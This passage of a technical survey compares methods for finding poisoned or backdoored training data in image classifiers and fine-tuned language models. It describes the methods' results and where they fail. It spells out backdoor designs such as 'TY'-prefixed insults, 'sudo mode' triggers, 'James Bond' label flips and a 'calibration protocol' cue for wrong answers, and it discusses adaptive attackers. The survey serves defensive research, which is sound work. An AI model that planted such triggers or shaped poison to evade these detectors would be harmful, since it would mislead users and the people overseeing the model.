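Well-learned poison can therefore end up at the bottom of the ranking. Reading the list from the bottom doesn't help much, because the easiest clean photographs are there too. TracIn's checkpoints help only if the developer saved one before the network learned the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite evidence that the loss on poisoned data often drops abruptly early in training.

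They did not test self-influence, but they plotted the gradient lengths of the training examples in two of their attacks. With a single checkpoint, TracIn's self-influence is the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so these plots show how a self-influence ranking would turn out. Gradient length was a poor guide to which examples were poisoned. In the speech attack, many clean recordings had longer gradients than any poisoned one, so a person working down the list would have started with those.

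### The influence graph

If poisoned examples support one another, a defender can look for that support. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses influence functions to estimate, for every pair of training examples, how much removing one would change the model's score for the other's label. The average of the estimates in both directions is the strength of the link between the two examples. Poisoned examples should then form a group with unusually strong links to one another. For text, where the trigger may be a single word, the method estimates one example's influence on each word of the other and keeps the largest value.

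The search looks for the group of examples with the highest average link. If the group could be any size, the search would always return the pair with the strongest link, since adding a third example can't raise the average. Sun and colleagues therefore fix the size in advance at the number of poisoned examples, which they assume the defender knows.

Suppose three stickered stop signs have links of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, two nearly identical clean photographs have a link of 0.9, and every other link is 0.1. The stop signs have the highest average link of any group of three, 0.73. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best group in a large graph, so Sun and colleagues use two shortcuts. Greedy search starts with the strongest pair and keeps adding the example that leaves the highest average. Here it starts with the two photographs, adds any third example and stops at an average of 0.37. Agglomerative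 search starts with every example as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the highest average. Here it merges the two photographs, then two of the stop signs, and then adds the third stop sign to that pair, which gives the correct group. Agglomerative search beat greedy search in all their tests.

Sun and colleagues deleted 1.5 times as many training examples as were poisoned, so at least a third of the deleted examples were clean, and then retrained. The table gives attack success rates for CIFAR-10 images with 5% poison and film-review sentences with 10%.

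| Attack | No defence | Best rival method | Influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: fixed patch | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Images: trigger is a natural feature of the scene | 93.4% | 82.6% | 41.1% |
| Images: trigger differs from image to image | 93.4% | 84.3% | 57.2% |
| Images: two images mixed | 93.4% | 75.5% | 34.7% |
| Text: inserted nonsense word | 98.6% | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Text: a word replaced by a synonym | 98.4% | 68.1% | 16.7% |
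| Text: sentence rewritten to a set grammatical pattern | 97.7% | 77.3% | 14.6% |

The competing methods included an early cosine-based method by Hammoudeh and Lowd and several that inspect internal representations. The graph's advantage is largest when the trigger is not a fixed mark, but the three harder image attacks still worked 35% to 57% of the time after cleaning.

Some of the figures deserve caution. Four image attacks have exactly the same success rate without a defence, and in a test that varied the share of poison in the film reviews, one row repeats the numbers for news articles. It is also unclear how the method avoids the low-loss penalty. Its links are ordinary influence scores from the finished model, so links between well-fitted poisons should be weak, and Sun and colleagues don't examine this.

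In practice, the assumed number of poisons is the bigger obstacle. Sun and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data if it is unknown, but a defender who has never seen an attacked input has nothing to tune it against. The search is also slow, which Sun and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. A set of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the search time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

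### Attacked inputs with too many strong influences

Hammoudeh and Lowd first look for attacked inputs, not poisoned training examples. An attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to strongly influence the attacked prediction. Ordinary predictions tend to rest on many weak influences and very few strong ones. An attacked input should therefore stand out because unusually many training examples influence it strongly, even if nobody has noticed that the model got it wrong. Their framework, FIT, ranks inputs on this basis.

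The defender first chooses the inputs worth checking. For each one, the program takes the label the model gave it and scores every training example with GAS, the renormalised version of TracInCP. It then converts each GAS score v into an anomaly score:

anomaly score = (v − median of all the scores) / Q

Q measures how widely the scores are spread. The program takes the absolute difference between every pair of scores, sorts these differences, and multiplies the value about a quarter of the way up the list by 2.22. On normally distributed data, which the scores of clean examples resemble, this gives the standard deviation. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the median and Q instead of the mean and standard deviation because a single extreme score can shift the mean or standard deviation by any amount, and the poisoned examples have the extreme scores. About half of the scores would have to be extreme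 to do the same to the median or Q.

Suppose the scores for one input, in arbitrary units, are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 20 and 22, and the last two belong to poisoned examples. The median is 1. The nine scores have 36 pairwise differences. The tenth smallest is 2, and Q is 2.22 times that, or 4.44. The two poisoned examples get anomaly scores of 4.3 and 4.7. With the mean (4.7) and standard deviation (9.5) in place of the median and Q, they would get only 1.6 and 1.8, because their own high scores inflate the mean and standard deviation.

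The program then ranks the inputs by their κ-th largest anomaly score, where the defender sets κ to a small number. With κ = 2, the input above gets 4.3, and an input whose nine scores run evenly from −3 to 5 gets 0.7. Using the second-largest score rather than the largest keeps an input from standing out merely because one training example is a near-copy of it. With several classes, the comparison works better among training examples and inputs that share the predicted label.

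Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on the four attacks they had used to test GAS. It found the attacked inputs almost perfectly for both backdoors and for the text attack. The convex-polytope attack targets only one input per trial, and that input's average rank was better than 1.25. They also tested four simpler rankings, two based on the model's confidence in its prediction and two on the input's distance from its nearest training examples. Only one of these did nearly as well as FIT, and only on the image backdoor. On the text attack, varying κ from 1 to 25 changed the AUPRC by about 2% at most.

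Each input the defender checks is a separate query. At the two and a half hours per query that GAS needed on the text model, checking a thousand inputs would take more than a hundred days on one GPU. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a rough first pass using only the final checkpoint, followed by the full calculation for the top tenth or so.

### Removal until the prediction changes

Once FIT has singled out an input, the same anomaly scores are used to choose which training examples to delete. The program removes every example whose score exceeds a cutoff, retrains the model, and runs the input again. If the model still gives the suspect label, the program computes new scores, lowers the cutoff if necessary, and repeats until the prediction changes. The change in prediction therefore determines how much to delete, whereas other cleaning methods rely on a threshold that someone has to guess.

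The table shows the results when the program started from one randomly chosen attacked input per trial.

| Attack | Success rate before | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poison | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Image poison, correct labels | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

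After cleaning, the attack always fails on the input the program started from, but the stopping rule guarantees this, so it is not evidence for the method. The small loss of clean data is evidence, since the program removed only about two of the 3,000 clean recordings in the speech data. A rival defence designed for the polytope attack removes 4.3% of the clean images on average.

The effect on other attacked inputs is even better evidence, because the program never used them. The attack success rate across all attacked inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% in the speech test and from 90.5% to 11.9% in the image backdoor test. Cleaning the training data using one attacked input thus nearly removed the backdoor, though the 12.4% of poisoned images that stayed in the image data probably preserved some of it.

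The stopping rule works only if the flagged prediction is wrong. If FIT flags an input that the model classifies correctly, the program will delete good data until the answer becomes wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore suggest starting from the most anomalous input that the model also misclassifies, so someone has to check the label. They also warn that an attacker could plant examples just to provoke needless deletion, and they propose a cap on deletions, beyond which a person takes over.

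### Where FIT's assumption fails

Hammoudeh and Lowd name three cases in which the method may miss an attack:

- If there are fewer poisoned examples than κ, they don't affect the κ-th largest score. This matters only for an input so easy to influence that a handful of examples is enough.
- If the poison makes up a large share of the data, say 10%, the strong influences are too common to count as outliers. Many published backdoor tests use about that much.
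- If the poisoned examples are no more influential on the attacked input than clean ones, nothing sets the input apart.

It is still unclear whether an attacker can bring about the last case. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with the polytope attack, using an attacker who knew the defence. The AUPRC for finding the attacked input fell by 9%, from 0.86 to 0.78, and the input's average position worsened from 1.16 to 1.28. In a separate test on the image backdoor, the AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples fell by 7%, to 0.93. The losses were small, but the team that built the defence also played the attacker in both tests.

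FIT can find an attacker's target only if it is among the inputs the defender checks. If the target is a bag that the airport has not yet scanned, ranking the other bags will not reveal it.

### Is a backdoor different from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can find a backdoor without assumptions like these. They added computer-generated hats to photographs of cats in ImageNet and kept the labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered dataset was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph of something else. Each altered training example was a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, which could easily occur in clean data.

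They also produced the effect of a backdoor without changing the training set. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can change the model's prediction to "tennis ball". Other researchers found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. Flagging the hats but not the tennis balls therefore requires a reason that can't come from the images alone.

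Existing defences get around this by making assumptions, which Khaddaj and colleagues sort by type. Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, some that the trigger is small, and some that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker can violate each of these assumptions, for instance by using a large trigger such as the hat.

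They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength through the margin of the correct answer, or of the attacker's label for a poisoned image. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature when the training subset contains exactly k such examples. Then

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

In the earlier case of four poisoned examples that each add 0.6 to the margin, the strength is 0.6 at every k. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding photographs of it quickly makes a model better at recognizing it, while adding one more photograph with grass in it makes little difference.

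The assumption has a practical basis. A backdoor that works must raise the margin a lot as the training set goes from containing none of the poisoned examples to containing all of them, so its strength must be large for some k. A natural feature stronger than the backdoor would make an even better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

### Searching for the strongest group

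Khaddaj and colleagues estimate strength with datamodels. They train 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which took about a day on 16 GPUs, and fit one datamodel for each training image. The result is a table of weights that estimates how much each training image raises the margin on each other one. They prove that, if the datamodels predict margins accurately, the strength of a feature is close to

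average weight of the group's members on one another − average weight of all other examples on the group's members

where the group is the set of training images that have the feature. Strength here means strength at the number of such images a random half usually contains. Finding the poison then becomes a search for the group with the largest value, much like the search in the influence graph but with weights learned from retraining, so the low-loss penalty doesn't arise.

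An exact search takes several days for one problem, even with commercial software, and requires knowing the group's size in advance. Khaddaj and colleagues instead try ten sizes between 10 and 5,120. For each size, they start from a random group and repeatedly make the one-for-one swap with an outsider that helps most, until no swap helps. They do this 1,000 times per size and score each image by how often it ends up in a final group, weighted across sizes. Then they delete the top 10% of images and retrain.

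In tests on CIFAR-10, the datamodel search cut the success rate of all eight attacks to below 4%, from as much as 99.2%. Half the attacks used false labels and half used correct ones, and the poisoned share of the data ranged from 1.5% to 10%. Accuracy on clean images dropped by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, because deleting 5,000 images to remove 750 poisoned ones also discards many clean ones. Another method, which assumes that poisoned data doesn't help the model with clean data, did slightly better on six of the attacks and kept more accuracy. On the other two, both with correct labels, it left success rates of 9.9% and 26.1%, compared with 3.6% and 3.4% for the datamodel search.

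### A hard case for the strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues checked the assumption before running the search. They used the true list of poisoned images to compute the backdoor's estimated strength on each training image and measured how well the estimates separated poisoned images from clean ones. The area under the ROC curve was at least 0.97 for seven of the attacks. For one attack with false labels and 5% poison it was 0.61, not far above chance.

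The problem was that the attack used too many poisoned images. There were 2,500, so each random half held about 1,250, which was more than enough for the model to learn the trigger. Adding one more to the subset made no difference, so the strength was essentially zero. The same thing happens in the redundant version of the four-example case. If any one poisoned example raises the margin from −1.0 to 1.4, the strength is 2.4 at k = 0 and zero after that. The argument for the assumption guarantees a large strength at some k, but the method measures strength at only one k, which depends on the subset size.

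When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50%, the area rose to 0.99. After they also doubled the share of deleted images to 20%, the search removed this attack too. Subsets of 50% had worked for an attack with the same amount of poison but a different trigger, so the right subset size depends on the attack as well as on the share of poison. The researchers found the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes, training another 100,000 models for each, and would not know which result to trust.

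The search also cannot identify a clean training set. If no images were poisoned, it would still rank them all and delete the top tenth, which might be the tennis ball images.

### Flagging inputs without the training data

The methods above all need the training set, which many defenders never receive. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) replaces it with a small set of trusted examples, on which the defender believes the model works normally. The method checks whether any trusted example can account for an output, rather than looking for the training example that caused it.

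Their method uses Bayesian influence functions, which replace the inverse Hessian with random sampling. The program nudges the model's parameters many times, using small training steps on the trusted data with added noise and a pull back towards the original values. At each setting it records the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, with the model's own answer as the label. If the new input relies on the same parts of the network as the trusted ones, their losses should rise and fall together. Invented losses for four settings show how this works:

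| Parameter setting | Trusted aeroplane | Clean aeroplane | Image with trigger, classified as aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with trusted aeroplane | | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The method passes the clean aeroplane and flags the triggered image. For images, Keenan and colleagues average the correlations within each class of trusted examples and keep the highest average, since a clean input should resemble at least one class. They use correlation instead of covariance because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more, and that variation can dominate the covariance.

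The proposed explanation for the low correlation is that a backdoor must change the parameters in directions where the loss on clean data is nearly flat. If it used directions where that loss curves sharply, accuracy would drop and someone would notice. In a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute an exact Hessian, it took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared length of clean gradients, and 1,605 to account for the same share for backdoored inputs.

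Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor across four data sets, at 5% poison. They rated each defence by how far it lowered the attack success rate, with a penalty for lost accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. But they set each detector's threshold at the point with the highest rating, which a defender can't do without known attacks. At 0.1% poison, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

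The gap was wider on language models. They fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to give a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their score separated triggered requests from normal ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, while four detectors that inspect internal representations reached 0.76 at best. On a backdoor trained to make the representations of triggered and normal requests similar, their score was 1.00 and the others ranged from 0.37 to 0.91.

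The method takes more computation than reading internal representations, so Keenan and colleagues would use it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less. It also needs trusted examples that the model handles in the normal way, and having correct answers for them isn't enough to establish that. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set carried the same trigger.

They suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5% of trusted examples raise an alarm. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, that gives about 500 false alarms for each real one. A flag also doesn't show what is wrong, because altered images that fool a clean model and photographs from an unrelated data set can trigger it too. The calculation doesn't use the training set, so it can't show which training examples caused the behaviour, how many there were or who supplied them. A defender who later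 obtains the training data could use the flagged input as the query for a trace.

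## Does attribution find poison in a language model's fine-tuning data?

Tests on language models have produced conflicting results. On fine-tuning sets of a few hundred to a few thousand examples, the same family of scores ranked planted poison at chance level in one experiment and close to the top in another. Three of the studies come from one group at Singapore Management University, which changed its explanation for the failures between 2024 and 2026.

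### Influence functions against a simpler comparison

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so there are far fewer gradients to compute. They tested three gradient-based scores: a plain dot product of gradients, influence functions with LiSSA, and DataInf, a faster approximation designed for LoRA. Their baseline, representation similarity, uses no gradients and compares the network's internal representation of the query with that of each training example.

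One test mixed 20 harmful requests, each with an answer that complied, into 230 harmless instructions. After fine-tuning on such a mixture, Llama 2 answered about 90% of held-out harmful requests, up from 0.24%. Another test added trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" to harmful instructions, using one, three or five different triggers. A training example counted as correct only if it had the same trigger as the query. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was correct for Llama 2, and what share of all the correct examples ranked in the top k, where k is the number of correct examples.

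| Test | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful among 250 examples | 0.1% / 13.4% | 0.3% / 14.3% | 7.3% / 13.6% | 97.7% / 51.3% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0% / 73.0% | 72.0% / 73.1% | 73.0% / 76.0% | 100% / 99.9% |
| Backdoor, three triggers | 32.7% / 21.4% | 37.0% / 24.1% | 52.0% / 35.4% | 100% / 99.1% |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6% / 24.8% | 42.6% / 24.9% | 26.0% / 26.9% | 100% / 91.3% |

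In the harmful-data test, a random pick would be correct 8% of the time, so the dot product, at 0.1%, did much worse than chance. It systematically ranked the harmful examples low. For one query, a set of instructions for insider trading, the top-ranked example was about recycling paper under DataInf, an explanation of linear regression under the other two gradient scores, and instructions for identity theft under representation similarity.

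The backdoor results look bad for the gradient scores, but perhaps less so for a defender who wants to delete all the poison and doesn't need to sort it by trigger. A score that detected the poison but didn't distinguish between five equally common triggers would get about 20% on the second figure, close to the 25% to 27% in the table.

Representation similarity had weaknesses too. On Mistral, its top-ranked example in the harmful-data test was correct 96% of the time, but only 16.1% of its top 20 were harmful. Li and colleagues describe its identification rate as nearly 100% in all settings, which is true only of the top-ranked example. The gradient scores also did well at matching arithmetic problems to training problems of the same kind, where all of them ranked a correct example first at least 94% of the time.

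### Three proposed reasons for the failures

Li and colleagues suggest that damping outweighs the curvature. With damping of 0.1, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 is multiplied by 1/0.101, or 9.90, and a direction with no curvature by 10. If nearly all directions are like these, they are all scaled by about the same number, and an influence function reduces to a plain dot product. The nearly identical results for the dot product and LiSSA are consistent with this. But a direction with a curvature of 5 is multiplied by only about 0.2, and training gradients probably lie mostly in the few directions with high curvature. The paper illustrates the argument with simulated random matrices, not the Hessian of a language model.

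They also attribute the gradient scores' poor performance to uncertain convergence. These scores were inaccurate and unstable at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

Their most basic objection is that parameter changes don't track behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful, although only the harmful data changed the model's safety. This comparison uses only the size of the change, whereas an influence score also depends on its direction, so the result is weak evidence against scores that start from a query.

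In all these tests, Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful or triggered examples were the most influential ones, without removing them to check. On the matching tasks, however, they fine-tuned new models on the examples each method had picked. The examples picked by representation similarity produced better models on two of the three data sets.

### Tracing through representations

The same group then built a method around the network's internal state. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, call it RepT, for representation gradient tracing. For each training example and for the query, it takes three steps:

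1. Run the prompt through the fine-tuned model and save the representation of its last token at one chosen layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation, not the parameters, and save the part for the first token of the response. This shows how the model's internal state would have to change to make that response more or less likely.
3. Join the two lists of numbers into one signature and score the training example by the cosine between its signature and the query's.

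RepT chooses the layer by measuring how similar each layer's representations are to the previous layer's on a small set of inputs typical of the task. It picks the layer with the lowest similarity, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum.

A small example shows what the gradient can add. Suppose the query and a poisoned example both have representation (1, 0) and gradient (0, 1), while a harmless example that contains the trigger but has a normal answer has the same representation and gradient (0, −1). With representations alone, both training examples have a cosine of 1 with the query. With the full signature, which joins the representation and the gradient, the poisoned example still has a cosine of 1, but the harmless one has 0. However, if the model already fits these responses, the gradients are short, and the published formula doesn't rescale the two halves before joining them.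 With gradients a hundredth as long, the harmless example's cosine rises to 0.9998.

The group tested RepT on three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. For the backdoor, they took 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, put "TY" in front of 5% of the prompts and inserted an insult into their answers. The fine-tuned models then gave the planted response to more than 99% of new prompts that began with "TY". Another test added 250 harmful examples to 4,750 clean ones. Two more used 900 clean examples and 100 with a false fact, such as giving sodium's symbol, Na, where the answer should be silver, or Korea in place of Canada. The table gives the range of AUPRC over the three models, computed on the top of each ranking.

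| Test | TracIn | TracIn, normalised | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "TY" backdoor | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.05–0.11 | 1.00 |
| Harmful answers | 0.12–0.26 | 0.33–0.59 | 0.59–0.73 | 1.00 |
| Na for silver | 0.55–0.70 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.25–0.33 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Korea for Canada | 0.54–0.74 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.39–0.51 | 0.93–0.96 |

LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity after adjusting them for the Adam optimizer. Every gradient method scored close to 0.05 on the backdoor, about the same as a random ranking.

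Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to response length. The loss on a response is an average over its tokens, and they found that short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a dot product favours them regardless of content. This could explain why harmless examples ranked highest so often in the 2024 test. Normalising helped on harmful answers, as expected, but it worsened the results on false facts and hardly changed the backdoor result. The models fitted the backdoor almost perfectly, so the low-loss penalty may have contributed, but Li and colleagues don't test that.

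RepT was also faster, taking 22 minutes on a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA, compared with 34 minutes for LESS and 20 hours for influence functions. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours. RepT can also score individual tokens in a training example, and in the silver test it highlighted the word "Na".

The near-perfect scores come from poison that was easy to find, since every poisoned prompt began with the same two letters, every poisoned answer contained an insult, and no harmless example carried the trigger. The group also compared RepT mainly with gradient methods. In an ablation, each half of the signature alone was worse at finding harmful examples than both together. But the backdoor results don't include plain representation similarity, which might have scored just as well there.

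### Inverting the sentiment of the query

Another detector still uses influence functions but changes the query, much as Δ-Influence does for images. In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2025) studies an attack on sentiment classification that changes a person's name to "James Bond" and the label to positive in 1,000 of 50,000 training examples. Putting "Sorry, NOT" in front of a test sentence reverses its meaning. An ordinary training example that supported the old answer should then oppose it, so its influence should change sign. A poisoned example teaches the model to associate James Bond with a positive label regardless of the rest of the sentence, so its influence should stay strong and keep its sign.

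The basic version flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. The queries in this test were the 100 test sentences with the most trigger words. Choosing them requires knowing the trigger, although Li says the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack.

The newest version uses six alterations in three categories. Two change words (a "Not:" prefix, antonyms), two change the phrasing (a paraphrase, a question that begins "Is it not true that"), and two change the grammar (adding "never", reordering clauses). One rule flags the examples whose influence varies most across the six. Another rule, voting, flags only examples that look suspicious in several categories. Li tested both rules on 1,000 film-review sentences, 3.3% of them poisoned. The last column is calculated from the other two.

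| Rule | Precision | Recall | Examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alteration | 3.5% | 100% | about 940 |
| Highest variance | 66% | 100% | about 50 |
| Voting | 100% | 91% | 30 |

The improvement is large, but the baseline flagged almost everything. The variance rule also contradicts the original idea that poisoned examples keep the same influence when the query changes, since it looks for the examples whose influence changes most. Li's explanation is that different alterations interact differently with the trigger, while clean examples invert consistently. But paraphrasing a query or reordering its clauses doesn't change the sentiment, so by the original reasoning a clean example's influence should flip under only some of the six alterations. The rule may work for a reason that nobody has identified yet.

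Li deleted the 50 examples that the variance rule flagged and fine-tuned again, and the share of positive answers returned to about the level of a clean model. The attack had only raised that share from 62.1% to 64.4% on average across 32 test tasks, although the increase was ten to twelve points on several sentiment tasks.

The method also worked on a different attack. Li poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so that a small coding model would answer "James Bond always wins" whenever the name appeared. Six of the ten top-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li deleted those 100 and retrained, the model never gave the planted answer, and its accuracy on ordinary problems was unchanged. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so Li removed only about a fifth of the poison, and roughly 60 poisoned problems must have remained. Deleting a fifth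 of the poison achieved nothing in the patch attack that Goel and colleagues studied. Li did not run a control that deleted 100 random problems, so something other than the removal may have ended the attack.

The paper that introduced the sentiment attack had proposed deleting the examples with the highest loss, but Li found no poison among the 1,000 highest-loss examples. This also supports the low-loss explanation.

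### Three choices behind every score

In 2026 the Singapore group came back to the question of why the methods disagree. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues argue that an influence is defined only after someone has fixed three things: the behaviour measure, the change made to the training example, and the training that follows the change. Common methods make different choices:

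| Method | Behaviour measure | Change to the example | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Output of a simple last layer | A push that ignores the label | One step |
| Gradient dot product | Loss on the query | Extra weight | One step |
| TracIn | Loss on the query | Extra weight | Steps added up over checkpoints |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | A tiny extra weight | Settling at a nearby minimum |
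| Leave-one-out | Any | Removal | Retraining |

The group tested how much each choice matters on the clothing classifier described earlier. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ranking by the margin instead of the loss gave a τ of 0.75, and ranking by the raw score of the correct class gave 0.41. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced similar rankings for tiny weights (0.98) and less similar ones for large weights (0.77).

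The raw score differs so much from the loss because it ignores the other classes. Suppose one training example raises the scores for "speed limit", "stop" and "warning" by 1 each, and another raises only "speed limit", by 0.5. The first example helps "speed limit" twice as much by the raw score, but it doesn't change the loss, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

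Despite this, the raw score sometimes works best. In a test on CIFAR-10, the group gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and ranked the images by how much they harmed predictions on 5,000 trusted images. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the wrong labels, where a random ranking scores 0.20.

| Method | Loss | Raw score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
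| TracIn | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Influence functions with LiSSA | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

TracIn is the worst method in the table when it uses the loss and the best when it uses the raw score. It did best with the raw score at every noise rate from 5% to 40% and on all four network designs. Deleting the 10% of training examples that TracIn ranked highest with the raw score, then retraining, raised test accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 points when TracIn used the loss. Deleting a random 10% lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

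### A backdoor with harmless look-alikes

The group's main test on language models uses poison that is harder to pick out. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, with responses that give a short explanation and then the letter of the answer. A poisoned prompt contains both a context label such as "Review Set Alpha" and a note that some "calibration protocol" is active. Its response gives a correct explanation but ends with the wrong letter. Another 500 prompts have the same note with the label "Practice Set", and their answers are correct. A method that only detects the trigger will also flag these harmless examples.

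After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 80.9% of prompts with both marks, and the model still answered about 94% of the other prompts correctly. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the 500 poisoned examples with four behaviour measures, where chance is about 0.10.

| Method | Loss on whole response | Loss on explanation | Score of answer letter | Margin of answer letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
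| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Single-step gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Representation similarity, which doesn't require choosing a behaviour measure, reached 0.492. It ranked 21% of the harmless examples with the trigger in its top tenth, about twice the share expected by chance. TracIn with the answer letter's score ranked 0.1% of them there.

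Poisoned and clean responses differ only in the answer letter, but the loss on the whole response averages the letter's loss with the explanation's. A measure based on the letter alone therefore works much better. The other three methods stayed near 0.2 even with this measure. The low-loss penalty is a likely cause, because these methods use a single model, and TracIn also uses checkpoints from before the model had learned the poison.

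The Llama 3.1 results fit that interpretation. The backdoor worked only 49% of the time, so the model had probably fitted the poisoned examples less well. TracIn fell to 0.464, while single-step gradient similarity rose to 0.448 and TRAK to 0.450. Representation similarity scored highest, at 0.626. On Gemma 2, where the attack succeeded 83% of the time, the results were close to those on Qwen3, and TracIn scored 0.855.

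The choice of query matters as much as the measure. TracIn's AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.061, below chance, when the query paired the triggered prompt with the correct answer, because the poisoned examples train the model against that answer. It was 0.308 with an untriggered prompt and the wrong answer. So an investigator needs to query with the prompt that failed and the wrong answer the model gave.

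### Removing what the scores picked out

Li and colleagues then deleted the top 500 examples from each ranking, a tenth of the data, and fine-tuned Qwen3 again. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Ranking | Poison removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer score | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
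| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| Single-step gradient similarity, answer score | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| LESS, whole response | 11.3% | 62.0% |
| Random choice | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| All the poison and nothing else | 100% | 5.0% |

Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed in any of these cases. Individual runs differed widely from the averages in the middle of the table. For representation similarity, the standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so the backdoor vanished in some runs and survived in others. LESS removed about as much poison as random choice but still ended at 62%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, probably because of luck in retraining.

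Filtering with TracIn's margin ranking left more than 120 poisoned examples, about 3% of the remaining data, but the attack still failed. Goel and colleagues' patch attack survived with 0.2% of the data poisoned. The harmless look-alikes may explain the difference, because they teach the model that the note alone doesn't change the answer, and the patch attack had no similar examples.

### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

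In a companion test without a trigger, the group gave 500 of the 5,000 science questions a wrong answer letter and another 500 an explanation taken from a different question. The best measure depended on which part was corrupted. For wrong letters, methods using the answer's score or margin reached AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, while those using the explanation's loss reached 0.11 to 0.13. For wrong explanations, single-step gradient similarity reached an AUPRC of 0.60 using the explanation's loss and 0.24 using the answer's margin.

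Representation similarity was no better than chance on either kind. The network represents a question with the wrong answer letter the same way as one with the right letter, at least until the end of the response. The group therefore multiplied the similarity by two slopes, one for the training example's loss and one for the query's behaviour measure. These show which answer the training example pushes the model towards and which answer the query is about. With both slopes, the AUPRC rose from 0.10 to 0.98 for wrong letters and from 0.10 to 0.51 for wrong explanations. One slope alone was not enough. Middle layers worked much better than the last one, which reached only 0.32 on the wrong letters. RepT gets similar information from the gradient of the representation, although this could have made little difference in the earlier tests.

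### Unsafe examples hidden among refusals

Every test so far came from researchers who also had a method or an argument to defend. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for attribution on language models, with ready-made models and a public leaderboard. One of its tasks hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary chats. A harder version adds safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals to similar requests. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over the unsafe data sets. The attribution methods used Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters).

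| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 |
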